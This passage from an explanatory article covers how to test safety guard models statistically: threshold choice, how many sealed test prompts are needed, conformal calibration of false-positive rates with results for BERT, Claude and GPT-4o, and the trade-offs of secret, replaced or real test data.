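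A team has similar freedom in choosing a threshold. Goehausen and Sousa found that the best threshold ranged from 0.20 to 0.65 across five parts of their data, although the F1 scores were all between 98.4% and 98.7%. When many thresholds look about equally good, a team that chooses one after seeing the test results can easily pick one that suits the test prompts in particular.

If the policy fails the sealed test, the next attempt needs a new sealed set. Even with new sets, repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. Suppose an inadequate policy has a 5% chance of passing any one test by luck. If the team makes ten attempts without improving the policy, the chance of at least one pass is about 40%. The log should therefore include failed attempts, so that readers can see how many attempts it took to pass.

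### How many sealed prompts are enough

For a rate p measured on n independent prompts, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

At 90% accuracy, the margin of error is 3.4 points with 300 prompts and 1.1 points with 3,000, so using ten times as many prompts shrinks the margin by a factor of only about three.

This formula doesn't work when the team finds no failures, because it gives a margin of zero. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A team that finds no failures can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3/n.

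| Prompts | Margin at 90% accuracy | Highest plausible rate after zero failures | Failures per million at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3.4 points | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1.1 points | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 12,000 | 0.5 points | 0.025% | 250 |
| 300,000 | 0.1 points | 0.001% | 10 |

For rare harms, the kind of test prompt matters as much as the number. Markov and colleagues measured a self-harm rate of 0.04%, or 400 violations per million messages. A random sample of 300 messages would probably contain none, so a guard could pass without being tested on any. If the guard instead catches all of 300 violating messages, its miss rate is probably below 1%, so it would miss at most about four of the 400, provided that the test messages resemble real ones.

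Testing the guard on harmless messages takes a much larger sample. If the guard flags none of 3,000 harmless messages, its false-positive rate could still be 0.1%. At that rate, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms in a million messages, more than twice the number of real violations, so most of its flags would be wrong.

The same arithmetic applies to AILuminate's top grade. With 1,000 official prompts per hazard, "Excellent" allows one violation. A system with one violation could have a true rate of almost 0.5%, nearly five times the limit. The overall grade is more precise because it uses all 12,000 prompts and allows 12 violations.

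All these figures assume independent prompts, and templates reduce the amount of independent information. If prompts come in groups of m, and the correlation between results within a group is ρ, the effective number of prompts is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If 3,000 prompts come in groups of ten, with each group written from one template, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is about 545. At 90% accuracy, the margin of error grows from 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points. Writing more templates would reduce that margin more than writing more prompts from each template.

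### Calibrating the false-positive rate with ConformalGuard

A team can also use separate data to choose a guard model's threshold. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, show how, using email filters as their example. They freeze the filter and run it on 2,000 legitimate emails that played no part in training or tuning. For each new email, they calculate

p = (1 + number of calibration emails with an equal or higher score) / (2,000 + 1).

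To keep the false-positive rate at or below 1%, the filter flags an email only if p is at most 0.01, which means that no more than 19 of the 2,000 calibration emails scored at least as high as that email.

The method works because a new legitimate email from the same source as the calibration emails is equally likely to have any rank among all 2,001 when there are no ties. Its chance of being among the 20 most suspicious is therefore just under 1%, however good or bad the filter is. Ties can only lower the false-positive rate, because the formula gives tied emails the least suspicious rank.

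Bista and colleagues compared this with the usual method of choosing a threshold on a validation set, with a target of 1%. They trained BERT, a small model, for the task and prompted the other two, which are general models, for a score.

| Model | False-positive rate, usual → conformal | Phishing and spam caught, usual → conformal |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% → 0.6% | 99.6% → 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% → 0.8% | 93.8% → 87.5% |
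| GPT-4o | 1.5% → 0.1% | 88.7% → 56.4% |

Overfitting probably doesn't explain Claude's 4.0% false-positive rate. The validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails, enough to measure a 1% rate to within about half a point. But Claude gave only 11 different scores, so the usual method may have put the threshold at a score that many legitimate emails shared. Raising the threshold by one step might have solved the problem without conformal calibration. GPT-4o's scores were just as coarse, which left no threshold close to the target. Averaging three runs produced finer scores and raised its detection rate to 73.2%, with a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

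The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so a small set can still give a poor threshold. With only 100 calibration emails, BERT's false-positive rate averaged 0.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. Bista and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 emails and a new calibration set after any change to the model or prompt.

The guarantee fails under distribution shift because the ranking argument no longer applies. If new legitimate emails tend to score higher than the calibration emails, more than 1% of them will rank in the top 20. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on emails from Enron and tested it on legitimate emails from another collection, the false-positive rate was 2.1%, about twice the target.

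They also show that the false-positive rate in this case can be at most α + ε, where α is the target and ε is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to any set of messages. This limit is often too loose to help. Suppose a classifier can tell the homework team's synthetic messages from real ones 95% of the time in an even mix. Then ε is at least 2 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.9, so with a 1% target, the limit on the false-positive rate is at least 91%. The actual rate might still be close to 1%, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

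The team can avoid most of this problem by calibrating on real messages. Nearly all real messages are harmless, so a random sample of about 2,000 would need only a quick check to remove violations. The team would have to repeat this when its users change, such as at the start of a school year. The guarantee also doesn't cover how many violations the guard catches, so the team still needs a sealed set to measure that.

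### What secrecy, replacement and real data cost

Outsiders can't check the labels in a hidden set, and Musawi and Lu note that private benchmarks raise concerns about transparency and reproducibility. Grading errors can matter a lot when failures are rare. Ghosh and colleagues consider mistakes by AILuminate's judges the largest source of error they have observed. If the judges wrongly marked 0.2% of safe responses as violations, a perfectly safe system would get about 24 violations on the official test, twice the number allowed for "Excellent". An outside auditor could check a sample under a confidentiality agreement. A team can also publish each set after retiring it, so that anyone can check the labels.

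Replacing prompts makes scores harder to compare over time, because the new ones may be easier or harder. Suppose the old rule scored 90% on last quarter's set and the new rule scores 89% on this quarter's. The new rule looks slightly worse, but if the old rule scores 86% on this quarter's set, the new rule is 3 points better. A team that still has the old version can avoid this problem by running both versions on the new set. MLCommons says it also compares results on new and old prompts. A gap between them can reveal a leak, although a difference in difficulty could produce the same gap.

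Even new prompts may have appeared in a model's training data, since developers may continue training after the cutoff date they announce. Musawi and Lu prefer tests like their cipher, where software can create unlimited new questions of similar difficulty and calculate the answers. That could work for a rule against sharing passwords, because software can insert a fake password into a message and label the message a violation. It wouldn't work for deciding whether a teenager who asks about a stunt wants help with it or is worried about it.

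Testing on real messages addresses the distribution shift that remains even when a team keeps its test set secret and replaces it, but real messages may contain names, health problems or confessions. Ghosh and colleagues considered real user prompts almost impossible to use in AILuminate, partly for this reason. The homework team has an easier task because it doesn't need to share its data with other companies. It can use only messages from users who have agreed, limit access to a few labelers and delete the messages after a fixed period. Removing names and other details protects users further, but can remove context that a labeler needs. A deletion deadline may prevent the team from moving a retired set of real messages into its tuning data, so it may have to keep only the scores and a description of the errors.
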